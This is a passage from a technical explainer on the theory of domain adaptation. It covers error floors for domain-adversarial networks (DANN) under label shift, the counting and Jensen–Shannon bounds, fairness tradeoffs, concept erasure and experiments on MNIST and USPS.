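A companion theorem shows that covariate shift plus a small λ* is not enough either. The source covers the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.97, label 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and label 1 from 0.99 to 1. The whole target lies between 0.99 and 1, interleaved with the source points as before, and its labels are either all 1 or all 0. In either case some threshold has a joint error of at most 2%, but again the data are not enough to tell which case it is.

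In the same set-up, a popular remedy, reweighting the source examples to resemble the target inputs, can help or hurt. The best threshold on the unweighted source is 0.97, because it misclassifies only the last 1% of the data, and it labels every target point 0. After reweighting, only that last 1% counts, and the best threshold labels every target point 1. Reweighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are all 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are all 0.

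The remaining pair, small divergence and a small joint error, suffices without covariate shift, as the upper bound showed, so Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant in this setting. As in the companion theorem, covariate shift holds on the square's raw inputs and one threshold rule fits both domains, but the divergence is as large as it can be. Keeping only x₁ removes the divergence but raises λ* to 1, so the missing assumption is now a small joint error instead of small divergence.

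*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) later proves that nobody can find a useful representation without some information about the target. If a representation does better than always predicting the same label on some target outside the source's range, it does worse than that baseline on infinitely many others. The proof uses the fact that covariate shift doesn't restrict labels where the source has no data, so one can give a new point a label that contradicts the prediction made from the representation.

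### Assumptions that restore the answer

The interleaved points look contrived because their labels may flip between neighbours at any scale. Assuming that nearby inputs usually share a label would exclude them, but it would not determine which rule is correct on the square, where each candidate rule is a single straight line. Labelling each target point by its nearest source point gets exactly half of the target wrong, because a point in the upper-right quadrant is nearer to the correct source quadrant only when x₁ < x₂.

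The original square lacks coverage, which requires the source to have at least some minimum density wherever the target has data. With coverage, covariate shift is enough to determine the target labels, given unlimited data. In the overlapping version of the square, the best rule on x₁ misclassifies 10% of the source and the best rule on x₂ misclassifies none, so the source labels identify the right feature. Jiao and colleagues prove more generally that if the ratio between the target and source densities stays within fixed limits, a representation that is sufficient on the source is also sufficient on the target, and b = 0. The ratio in the overlapping square is either 9 or 1/9. In the original square the ratio has no such limits, and x₁ is sufficient on the source but has b = 1.

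Even when the source distribution covers the other quadrants, a finite sample may not. If only 0.1% of source emails fall outside the two original quadrants, a training set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and x₁ and x₂ then fit the sample equally well. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related and with a small class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are easy to obtain, and the labelled source sample can stay at an ordinary size.

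Partial coverage can be enough with further assumptions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) considers data grouped by label and background, such as two kinds of birds photographed on land or water, where one group never appears in the source. If the groups are the quadrants of a square, the source fills three of them, whereas Johansson and colleagues' source fills only two. The method estimates how common each group is in the target by matching distributions, and it comes with an upper bound on the target error. Extending the guarantee to three labels and two backgrounds requires three additional assumptions, each about a set of inputs that identifies one group. A background that is new in the target makes the problem much harder.

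One can also restrict the classifier to thresholds of the form "predict 1 when z is above t". Then x₁ has a source error of at least 50%, and DANN picks x₂. This assumes that longer mail is, if anything, more likely to be spam. In the second world, where short mail is spam, the same restriction makes DANN pick the feature that is wrong on the whole target.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make such beliefs explicit by assuming that the source, the target and the labelling rule are drawn together from a known distribution. They object that worst-case analyses give too much weight to hard but rare problems, so they score a learner by its average target error over these draws. The best learner computes the probability of each labelling rule given the data, then gives each target input its most probable label. The paper measures a problem's difficulty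 by the uncertainty about target labels that remains after seeing the data, and proves that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on any learner's error.

If the two worlds of the square are equally likely beforehand, the remaining uncertainty is one bit per target label, and no learner can average below 50% error. If the world where x₂ matters has a probability of 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and the best learner uses x₂ and averages 10% error. The data are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the designer's prior knowledge.

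## Cats and dogs in different proportions: the error floor when labels shift

In the interval and square examples, the wrong aligned representation ruined the target predictions, but a good one also existed. When the classes have different proportions in the two domains, no good aligned representation exists. Every classifier on aligned features must make errors in at least one domain, and the size of the mismatch sets a minimum for the sum of the source and target errors.

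*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs. Half of the source photographs show dogs, but only a quarter of the target photographs do. The two domains share no photographs, and one labelling rule is correct for every photograph.

Suppose an encoder aligns the features perfectly and the classifier makes no source errors, so it predicts "dog" for half of the source. Since the target features have the same distribution as the source features, it also predicts "dog" for half of the target. Out of 1,000 target photographs, 250 show dogs, but the classifier labels 500 as dogs, so at least 250 of those are cats. The target error is at least 25%, and the classifier mislabels at least a third of the cats.

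### A proof from counting predictions

Let ρ_S and ρ_T be the shares of positives in the two domains, and let q_S and q_T be the shares of inputs that the classifier predicts to be positive. In each domain, false positives raise q above ρ and false negatives lower it:

q − ρ = (share of false positives) − (share of false negatives)

The error ε is the sum of the same two shares, so |q − ρ| is at most ε.

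Wu, Winston and colleagues prove that if the features are aligned and the source error is zero, then

ε_T ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T|

Zero source error gives q_S = ρ_S, and alignment gives q_T = q_S. The target error is therefore at least |q_T − ρ_T| = |ρ_S − ρ_T|.

This holds even if the source classifier makes mistakes, as long as it predicts cats and dogs in the source's proportions, which it does whenever its false positives and false negatives balance. Suppose 5% of the source photographs are cats that it labels as dogs, and another 5% are dogs that it labels as cats. Its source error is 10%, but it still predicts "dog" half the time, so the target error is still at least 25%. Source errors reduce this minimum only if they shift the predictions towards the target's proportions.

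For features that are not perfectly aligned, the triangle inequality gives

|ρ_S − ρ_T| ≤ |ρ_S − q_S| + |q_S − q_T| + |q_T − ρ_T|

The term |ρ_S − q_S| is at most ε_S, and |q_T − ρ_T| is at most ε_T. The middle term compares the probabilities that the two domains give to one event in feature space, "the classifier predicts positive", so it is at most the total variation distance. Rearranging gives an error floor:

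ε_S + ε_T ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T| − TV(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this inequality for groups of people instead of domains in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. In the cats and dogs example, the joint floor is 25% with perfect alignment, 15% at a total variation distance of 0.1, and zero at 0.25 or more.

Perfectly aligned features can reach this floor, so it cannot be raised for them. Suppose the encoder ranks each photograph within its own domain by how much it looks like a dog, and outputs the rank as a number z from 0 to 1. Then z is uniform in both domains, the source dogs lie above 0.5, and the target dogs lie above 0.75. A threshold t between 0.5 and 0.75 has a source error of t − 0.5 and a target error of 0.75 − t, which always add up to 25%. At t = 0.75 the target error is zero. But DANN's label loss counts only source errors, so training favours t =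 0.5, where the target error is 25%.

### Zhao and colleagues' theorem

Zhao and colleagues proved a floor of the same kind with a different distance. It starts from the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(P‖Q), which is the average of log₂(P/Q) over samples from P. Let M be the equal mixture of two distributions P and Q. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

D_JS ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is needed because, unlike D_JS, it obeys the triangle inequality.

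D_JS is also the average number of bits of information that a sample gives about its domain when a fair coin flip decides the domain. DANN's domain classifier predicts the domain from the features, and the best possible classifier has an average loss of 1 − D_JS bits.

The theorem applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) )²

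The proof takes four steps.

1. *Data processing.* The classifier computes its prediction from Z alone, so the prediction can't reveal more about the coin than Z does. The distance between the predicted label distributions in the two domains is therefore at most d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)).
2. *The square-root lemma.* An inequality known as Lin's lemma states that D_JS is at most the total variation distance. Within one domain, the total variation distance between the true and predicted labels is |ρ − q|, which is at most ε. So the Jensen–Shannon distance between them is at most √ε.
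3. *The triangle inequality.* Going from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and finally to the target labels gives d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) ≤ √ε_S + d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)) + √ε_T.
4. *The final inequality.* For any two non-negative numbers, √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)). Applying this to the two errors, then squaring and halving, gives the theorem.

### Why the theorem gives 2.4% instead of 25%

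If one domain is 50% dogs and the other is 25%, D_JS between their label distributions is 0.049. With perfectly aligned features, the theorem then implies that the source and target errors sum to at least about 2.4%, roughly a tenth of the floor from counting predictions.

| Positives in source | Positives in target | Joint floor from counting | Joint floor from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
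| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Most of the slack in the theorem comes from Lin's lemma, which is loose when two distributions are similar. The label distributions of the two domains differ by 0.25 in total variation but only by 0.049 in Jensen–Shannon divergence. The final inequality loses another factor of two when all the errors fall in one domain. With zero source error, the third step implies a target error of at least 4.9%. Since D_JS never exceeds the total variation distance, the theorem's floor for perfectly aligned features is at most half the floor from counting.

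Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest, since it gives 0 on the interval example. Counting predictions also gives a bound of 0 there.

When alignment is imperfect, the theorem can give a higher floor than the counting argument. Suppose the source has no dogs, a quarter of the target photographs show dogs, and the representation is a single binary feature that is on for 37.5% of the source and 62.5% of the target. The counting argument subtracts the total variation distance between the features, 0.25, from the difference in dog proportions, also 0.25, which gives a floor of zero. The theorem gives a floor of about 1.2%.

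DANN's domain loss provides an estimate of D_JS for the features, which can be used to calculate the theorem's error floor. If the loss for the cats and dogs were 0.98 bits per example, the estimate would be 0.02 and the joint floor about 0.3%. But a mediocre domain classifier underestimates the distance between the domains, which makes the calculated floor too high.

### Many classes, conditional alignment and separate encoders

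*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to any number of classes. Only the square-root lemma needs a new proof. Each misclassified input moves one count from its true class to another, so the total variation distance between the distributions of true and predicted labels is still at most the error rate.

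This step and the triangle inequality also extend the error floor we found by counting to more than two classes. Suppose the source has 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% rabbits, and the target has 20% cats, 30% dogs and 50% rabbits. The total variation distance between the two label distributions is 30%, so the joint error on perfectly aligned features is at least 30%.

The extension also covers *conditional domain adversarial networks* (CDAN), a variant of DANN. Its domain classifier receives the features multiplied by the predicted probability of each class, which gives one block of numbers per class. This is meant to let it compare the domains class by class, but it has to use predicted classes because the target has no labels. If the network predicts a single class with certainty, only that class's block is non-zero, so the prediction can be recovered from the blocks. The data-processing step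 therefore still applies, and aligning the blocks also forces the predicted proportions to match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the same argument holds for any layer, or combination of layers, that determines the prediction.

Using a separate encoder for each domain doesn't help either, as Zhao and colleagues prove in a corollary. The proof compares only the distributions of features, so it doesn't matter how the encoders produce them.

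The proof does require both domains to share a classifier. In the ranking example, thresholds of 0.5 for source photographs and 0.75 for target photographs would classify every photograph correctly. The features are still perfectly aligned, but the predicted proportions of cats and dogs now differ between the domains. Choosing the target threshold requires knowing that a quarter of the target photographs show dogs, which can't be determined from the aligned features.

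### A higher floor does not mean a higher error

Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a lower bound on the joint error. They write that when label distributions differ significantly, minimising the feature distance and the source error "will only increase the target error". The theorem doesn't imply this, because raising the bound has no effect on a classifier whose error is already well above it.

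Suppose a classifier trained only on the source labels every target photograph a dog, perhaps because of the backgrounds, and so has a target error of 75%. If alignment then produces the ranked features above, the target error falls to 25%, even though the floor has risen from 0% to 25%. The elbow X-rays discussed earlier may be a real example. Under perfect alignment, the difference in class mix between the public and hospital images would imply a joint floor of 13%, but DANN more than halved the error on the hospital images.

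Tachet des Combes and colleagues conclude that algorithms that learn invariant representations and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. They are right about what the objective rewards. A classifier that is correct in both domains predicts "dog" for 50% of the source and 25% of the target. A domain classifier that guesses "source" for every predicted dog and "target" for every predicted cat would then be right 62.5% of the time, so DANN penalises the correct solution.

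The penalty is small, since fully aligning features that reveal only the correct label would raise the best domain classifier's loss by just 0.049 bits per example. But this alignment need not increase the label loss, because the resulting errors can all fall on target photographs, which have no labels. Whether this matters in practice depends on how far training goes and how bad the classifier was without alignment. On handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues saw target accuracy rise quickly and then decline slowly.

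As in the interval example, more data does not help. More unlabelled target photographs would let the encoder align the features more accurately, and closer alignment raises the error floor.

The error floor can still apply when the domain classifier is weak. Features can fool a weak classifier while still being far from aligned, but the counting proof only requires q_S and q_T to be close. If the domain classifier's network could compute h, it could use h's prediction as its guess about the domain. So when the best guess from such a network has error e on equal numbers of examples from each domain, |q_S − q_T| is at most 1 − 2e. With e = 45%, the predicted shares of dogs differ by at most 10 points, and the joint error is at least 15% however different the features are in other respects. The floor stops applying if h is more complex than anything the domain classifier could compute, or if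 the trained domain classifier is far from the best its network could achieve.

### The same arithmetic for groups of people

The proof also applies when S and T are not domains. Zhao and Gordon apply it to two groups of people, such as men and women, in a model that predicts income or the risk of reoffending. A classifier satisfies *demographic parity* if it gives positive predictions at the same rate in both groups. One way to achieve this is to train features from which an adversary cannot tell the groups apart, as in DANN.

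Let Δ be the absolute difference between the two groups' true rates of positives. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least Δ, so at least one group has an error rate of at least Δ/2. This applies whether or not the classifier uses learned features. If group membership determines the label, then Δ = 1, and a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone in the other.

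The floor weights the two groups equally, whatever their sizes, so the error over the whole population can be small even if the error on a small minority is large.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on records from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women do, so Δ is 19.7 percentage points. They trained a network with three hidden layers, then added an adversary that predicts gender from the last hidden layer, and increased the adversary's weight from one version to the next. Each version's error floor is Δ minus the gap between its predicted rates for men and women.

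| Weight of the adversary | Gap in predicted rates | Floor on joint error | Measured joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 0.8% | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 8.4% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.5% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 16.9% | 36.0% |

The results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they report, but the floor explains little of the increase in error. Between no adversary and a weight of 5, the floor rises by almost 16 points and the measured error by only 2. Between weights of 5 and 50, the floor barely moves and the error rises by 6.5 points. The strongest adversary probably removes useful information unrelated to the difference in rates.

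They also prove that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar and the labels contain little noise, aligned features keep the groups' error rates close. In the census experiment, the difference between the error rates hardly changed, going from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one. Equal error rates don't conflict with accuracy the way equal prediction rates do. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out, a perfect classifier has equal error rates in both groups even when their true rates of positives differ.

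The added error is easier to manage in fairness problems than in domain adaptation. A designer with labels for both groups can measure it and may decide to accept it for the sake of parity, for example because the labels reflect past discrimination. In adaptation, alignment is only a means to accuracy, and the designer has no target labels to measure the added error with.

### Between full accuracy and full invariance

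*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes the tradeoffs between perfect alignment and full accuracy. It scores a representation Z by how much information Z carries about the label Y, which should be high, and about an attribute A, such as the group or the domain, which should be low. The paper assumes that the input determines both Y and A, so any loss is due to the representation.

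Two results fix the ends of the trade-off, where H is entropy, the uncertainty of a variable in bits:

- If Z carries no information about A, it can carry at most H(Y) − Δ · H(A) bits about Y.
- If Z keeps all the information about Y, it must carry at least I(A;Y) bits about A, the amount that the label alone reveals.

If we pool equal numbers of photographs from each domain in the cats and dogs example, H(Y) is 0.954 bits, H(A) is 1 bit and Δ is 0.25. A representation with no information about the domain loses at least 0.25 bits about the label. A representation that keeps all the information about the label has to reveal only 0.049 bits about the domain. Full alignment therefore loses about five bits of label information for every bit of domain information it removes.

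The ranked features reach this limit. Photographs with z below 0.5 are all cats, and those with z above 0.75 are all dogs. The quarter of photographs in between are dogs in the source and cats in the target, so the features leave one bit of uncertainty about the label of each.

The loss depends on the balance of source and target photographs in the pool. If only one photograph in ten came from the target, H(A) would be 0.469 bits and the minimum loss would be 0.117 bits. A classifier can then achieve invariance by making most of its errors on the smaller group.

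Randomising between the two extreme representations can achieve any point on the straight line between their scores, so a representation above this line is provably worse than some alternative. For example, features that carry 0.03 bits about the domain and lose 0.15 bits about the label are above the line, because 0.03/0.049 + 0.15/0.25 is about 1.2, which is more than 1. This test requires labels from both domains, so it can be applied in fairness, where a designer can estimate all the quantities, but not in unsupervised adaptation.

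A floor can also arise in *domain generalization*, where the designer has labelled data from several source domains and wants a model for unseen domains. Zhao, Dan and colleagues show that if the features carry no information about which source domain an input came from, the average cross-entropy loss over the source domains is at least Δ · H(A). Because every training domain has labels, the designer can at least see this loss during training.

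When Y is a number instead of a class, they also derive the curve between the extremes. The curve is exact under a condition that holds, for example, for Gaussian features. Let r be the correlation between Y and A. Features that explain none of the variance of A can explain at most a share 1 − r² of the variance of Y, which is 75% for r = 0.5. If the features can explain 5% of the variance of A, the limit rises to 91%, and at 25% it reaches 100%. Most of the loss therefore comes from removing the last 5%.

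### Removing a concept from trained features

Research on *concept erasure* faces the same limits. Concept erasure aims to edit a trained model's features so that they no longer reveal some attribute, such as a person's gender. *MUtE* (2026) defines perfect erasure as making the distribution of the edited features identical for every value of the attribute, which is alignment, with the attribute in place of the domain. Constant maps satisfy this definition too, so a method must also aim to keep useful information.

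*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information features can keep after an attribute A is erased from them. It assumes finitely many possible inputs, each occurring with only one value of A. If the edited features Z reveal nothing about A, they carry at most H(X|A) bits about the original features X, the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Every bit kept beyond that reveals at least one bit about A. For an attribute with two equally common values, perfect erasure therefore removes at least one bit in total, which seems small for features that may carry hundreds.

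The limit doesn't depend on which information survives, because concept erasure isn't defined for a particular task. In the interval example, with evenly spaced points instead of continuous intervals and the domain as the concept, sliding and flipping both erase the domain perfectly. Both also reach the limit, because z and the domain together identify the original point. Yet sliding gives a joint error of 1, while flipping gives 0.

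He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, do consider a task, and they find a conflict that also applies to adaptation. Suppose a score computed from the features averages 1 for dogs and 0 for cats in both domains. Its overall average then equals the share of dogs, which is 0.5 in the source and 0.25 in the target, so the features are not aligned. If the features are aligned and the score still separates dogs from cats on average, its average for at least one of the two classes must differ between the domains. Alignment under label shift therefore creates conditional shift, even if each class originally looked the same in both domains.

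He and colleagues prove this for *linear guardedness*, the weaker requirement that the average features are the same for every value of the attribute, which is enough to prevent linear classifiers from predicting the attribute. Their main test uses LEACE, an erasure method that achieves linear guardedness on the data used to fit it while changing the features as little as possible. One dataset has 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

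They also derive a formula for how much erasure lowers a linear score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in each group. Suppose the AUROC for the X-rays is 0.90 before erasure, both within and across the groups with and without a tube. The formula then predicts that it falls to 0.62 when the positive case has a tube and the negative case doesn't. These comparisons make up about 39% of all pairs, so the overall AUROC would fall by about 0.11. Across 85 pairs of attributes in a dataset of celebrity faces, the predicted drops tracked the measured ones.

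LEACE also left a good deal of the chest-tube information in place. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the features still revealed who had a tube. The erasure looks successful because an attacker given only the erased features did worse than one given only the diagnosis. He and colleagues propose erasing the attribute separately within each diagnosis, which leaves in place the information that the diagnosis itself gives about the tube. This recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost, and within each diagnosis the features revealed about as much about the tube as they did after LEACE. The equivalent in adaptation is class-conditional alignment, which is hard because the target has no labels.

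Linear guardedness does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering an erased attribute, and Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear erasure methods are also vulnerable to these classifiers. Their method trains a series of encoders, each of which further reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence between the features and the attribute. They record task accuracy after each step to trace how much is lost as erasure proceeds. Less accuracy was lost with features from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information better.

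This is consistent with the floor, which concerns only the part of the label that overlaps with the attribute. An experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) varies this overlap directly. One hidden variable depends on the concept to a controlled degree, and two others are independent of it. As the dependence increases, the edited features still contain almost no information about the concept, and the two independent variables remain almost perfectly recoverable, but information about the dependent variable gradually disappears.

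## Synthetic data and handwritten digits: measured losses against the predicted floor

The error floor applies in full only when the features are perfectly aligned, and no trained network aligns them perfectly. In 2019, three groups of researchers tested how close DANN comes to the floor in practice. They used small datasets with known target labels, so they could measure target accuracy, which real users of the method can't. A classifier with no source errors on perfectly aligned features can't have a target accuracy above 100% minus the floor.

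### Gaussian clusters with a cap of 60%

The cleanest test is in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, which uses points in a plane drawn from one Gaussian cluster per class. In the source, class 0 lies to the left of the origin and class 1 to the right. The target has the same clusters with the two coordinates swapped, so class 0 lies below the origin and class 1 above. A single rule, predicting class 1 whenever the coordinates add up to more than zero, classifies about 97% of each domain correctly.

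Half of the source points belong to class 1, against 90% of the target points. If the features are perfectly aligned and the classifier makes no source errors, it predicts class 1 for 500 of every 1,000 target points, although 900 belong to that class. In the best case, all 500 of those predictions are correct, as are the predictions for the 100 class 0 points, so the accuracy is 60%. In the worst case, all 100 class 0 points are among the 500 predicted as class 1, and the accuracy is 40%.

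DANN averaged 59.1% accuracy, and source-only training averaged 89.4%. When Wu, Winston and colleagues gave the target balanced classes as well, every method except source-only training passed 99%, including DANN. The clusters, and therefore the difficulty of matching them, were the same in both experiments, so the change in class proportions alone put DANN 30 points behind source-only training. In a plot of DANN's features, some of the target's class 1 points sit in the region that the source uses for class 0, which is the mechanism that the floor predicts.

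The average of 59.1% is close to the 60% cap, but the reported spread of 5.1 points across five runs means that at least one run exceeded it. That run's features must have been imperfectly aligned, or its classifier must have made source errors. The setting also favours tight alignment, because the encoder outputs only two numbers and a domain classifier with two layers of 50 units can detect most differences between distributions in two dimensions.

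A variant of DANN that replaces the domain classifier with the Wasserstein distance averaged 50.8%, with a spread of 32.1 points. The floor can't explain this result, even though the mean falls between 40% and 60%, because runs confined to that range can't differ by anything like 32 points. Some runs must have failed, or succeeded, for other reasons. Adversarial training is unstable enough to cause this. One of the repaired methods proposed in the same paper reached only 20% in two of its five runs, even though its objective permits the correct solution. Wu, Winston and colleagues found that the encoder's weights were clearly larger in the failed runs, which probably let it map neighbouring inputs far apart.

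### Half of the digits missing from the target

The second test in the paper uses MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digits. The source always contains all ten digits in equal numbers. The target contains all ten, only 0 to 4, or only 5 to 9.

When five of the ten digits are missing from the target, a classifier with perfect alignment and no source errors still predicts each digit for 10% of the target. Half of its predictions are then digits that never occur there, so its accuracy is at most 50%. Perfect alignment would therefore lower accuracy wherever source-only training does better than 50%. Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives a weaker cap of 84%.

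| Source and target | Digits in the target | Source-only accuracy | DANN accuracy | Change with DANN | Smallest loss under perfect alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | −24.3 | 24.3 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | −31.3 | 9.5 |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7% | 78.5% | +11.8 | none |
| USPS to MNIST | 0 to 4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | −11.8 | 19.4 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5 to 9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | +6.8 | none |
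| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4% | 81.9% | +32.5 | none |

Source-only training doesn't use the target images, so its accuracy on all ten digits should be the average of its accuracies on the two halves, and in both directions it is, to within half a point. DANN does use the target images, and its results don't average this way. From MNIST to USPS, its accuracies on the two halves average 39.1%, almost exactly half of the 78.5% it reaches on all ten digits. We would expect this if DANN predicted absent digits for half of the images and classified the rest as accurately as before. The match is partly luck, since the accuracies on the two halves differ widely, at 50.0% and 28.2%.

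One result matches the cap, and the others fall above or below it. On the digits 5 to 9 in USPS, DANN lost 31 points, but the cap accounts for fewer than 10 of them. The cap describes the best perfectly aligned representation, and nothing in the objective steers training towards it. If half of the source has to be matched with images of the wrong digits, the encoder can also match some of the remaining images wrongly without increasing either loss.

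The result for 0 to 4 in MNIST exceeds the cap by 7.6 points, which the floor allows. The floor on the joint error is 50% minus the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, so a target error of 42.4% only requires the source error and that distance to add up to at least 7.6%. If the source error were zero, the best possible domain classifier would need to be right only 53.8% of the time, which in practice would look like successful alignment.

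For the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, DANN beat source-only training. The paper leaves out this exception when it says DANN does much worse under label shift. Source-only training reached only 30.3% accuracy, 20 points below the cap, so alignment had room to help even with half of the digits missing. The gain is about twice the spread of either result, so it is probably real, but DANN still misclassifies most images.

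The exception matters because later work often states the 2019 result more strongly than it was proved. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), for example, cites it for the claim that aligning P(Z) "provably fails when label distributions differ across domains". But a higher floor doesn't imply a higher error, and alignment reduced the error for the MNIST digits 5 to 9.

These experiments are also small, with about 2,000 images from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS, which is why the baselines are low. With a stronger baseline, alignment could raise accuracy less and lower it more.

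### What the aligned features still contain

Johansson and colleagues asked whether a network that misclassifies target digits has discarded the information that distinguishes them, or has kept that information and assigned the wrong labels.

The source is the full MNIST dataset, and the target is MNIST with digits removed one after another. The domains do not otherwise differ, so source-only training is already a good solution and alignment has nothing to add. If the digits are equally common, removing k of them sets the floor at k × 10%. In a parallel experiment, the target is MNIST-M, which shows the digits on coloured backgrounds, with the same digits removed.

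A parameter α controls the strength of alignment. At 0 the network trains on source labels only, at 0.5 the label loss and the alignment term have equal weight, and at 0.6, the highest value, alignment has 1.5 times the weight of the label loss. After training each network, Johansson and colleagues also froze its encoder and fitted a second classifier to the *target* labels. This measures how much information the features contain about those labels, though it can't be done in a real adaptation problem, where the target labels are unavailable.

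With MNIST as the target, DANN's accuracy fell steadily as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M, alignment helped while few digits were missing and eventually did no better than source-only training. The cap implies a limit of this kind. With five digits missing, it is 50%, which is below the somewhat more than 55% accuracy that source-only training reaches on MNIST-M in earlier studies, so close alignment should have lost its advantage by then.

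The classifier fitted to target labels, by contrast, did almost as well as a network trained on target labels from the start. The encoder had therefore kept most of the information needed to tell the target digits apart, and the failure came from using one classifier for both domains. The same happens with the ranked cats and dogs, where the right threshold would classify every target photograph correctly, but training on the source labels gives a different one.

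This result rules out the explanation that alignment scrambles the features, like a random projection, until nobody can recover the digit. It doesn't single out label shift as the cause. A classifier fitted to target labels would also be perfect on the slid interval, where it would only have to reverse the source classifier's predictions, and on the misleading coordinate of the square. These representations keep the target's classes apart but place them where the source has different classes. The test also doesn't show that λ* is small, since the fitted classifier has no error on the slid interval even though λ* is 1 there.

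Handwritten digits are easy to classify, so a new classifier trained on labels can do well even on mediocre representations. Johansson and colleagues also plotted the features with the digits 0, 1 and 2 missing from the target, and the classes were less clearly separated than with equal proportions. Alignment under label shift therefore had some effect on the features, even if a new classifier could compensate for most of it.

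If the classifier is at fault, one could adapt it and leave the features alone. Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this without target labels in *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*. They observed that in many datasets the labels vary mostly along the few directions in which the features vary most. Their method finds those directions in the unlabelled target data and penalises the classifier for relying on any others. On two-class tasks built from MNIST and USPS, it stayed accurate when one domain was imbalanced, but the domain-adversarial baseline did not.

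### Accuracy that peaks within ten iterations

Zhao and colleagues left the class proportions unchanged and tracked DANN's target accuracy during training. They reduced images from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels so that one small network could process them all. In each of four pairings, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source training accuracy kept rising. A user without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would have no way of knowing when to stop training.

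Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the differing label proportions, but the differences are modest. In the counts that Imani and colleagues list, zeros and ones make up 21% of the MNIST training images and 30% of those in USPS, so the floor for this pair is at least 9%. A floor of about that size forces a decline only if the accuracy was already above roughly 91%. For a network that peaks lower, closer alignment could in principle still have raised the accuracy.

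Ordinary overfitting could also explain the decline in target accuracy. A network that keeps training on the source may learn details that don't carry over to the target, which can lower its target accuracy even without a domain classifier. A curve for source-only training over the same iterations would have settled this, but the plots show the unadapted network as a single horizontal line. They also include no source-target pair with identical class proportions, where the decline should disappear if label shift is the cause.

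An appendix comes closer to such a comparison. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept all of USPS as the target. In another, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source's zeros. If the digits were equally common originally, the reduced classes make up 23% of the source in both experiments, against 50% of the target, and the floor rises to 27%. The decline was larger than before and much larger than the variation between five random seeds, so erratic training is an unlikely explanation. But these experiments also used more powerful networks, so the imbalance was not the only thing that changed.

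Experiments that vary only the class proportions are more informative. Tachet des Combes and colleagues generated 100 adaptation tasks from MNIST to USPS by keeping a random share of each digit, between 10% and 100%. They removed images from the source in 50 tasks and from the target in the other 50. DANN's accuracy dropped sharply as the label distributions moved apart, and so did that of CDAN, the variant whose domain classifier also receives the predicted classes. Training on fewer images could itself lower accuracy, but importance-weighted versions of both methods stayed accurate on the same tasks.

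The theorem's floor is below 7% even for the most mismatched of these tasks. Counting predictions gives a higher floor, but DANN can lose far more accuracy than either floor requires, as the results for digits 5 to 9 in USPS showed.

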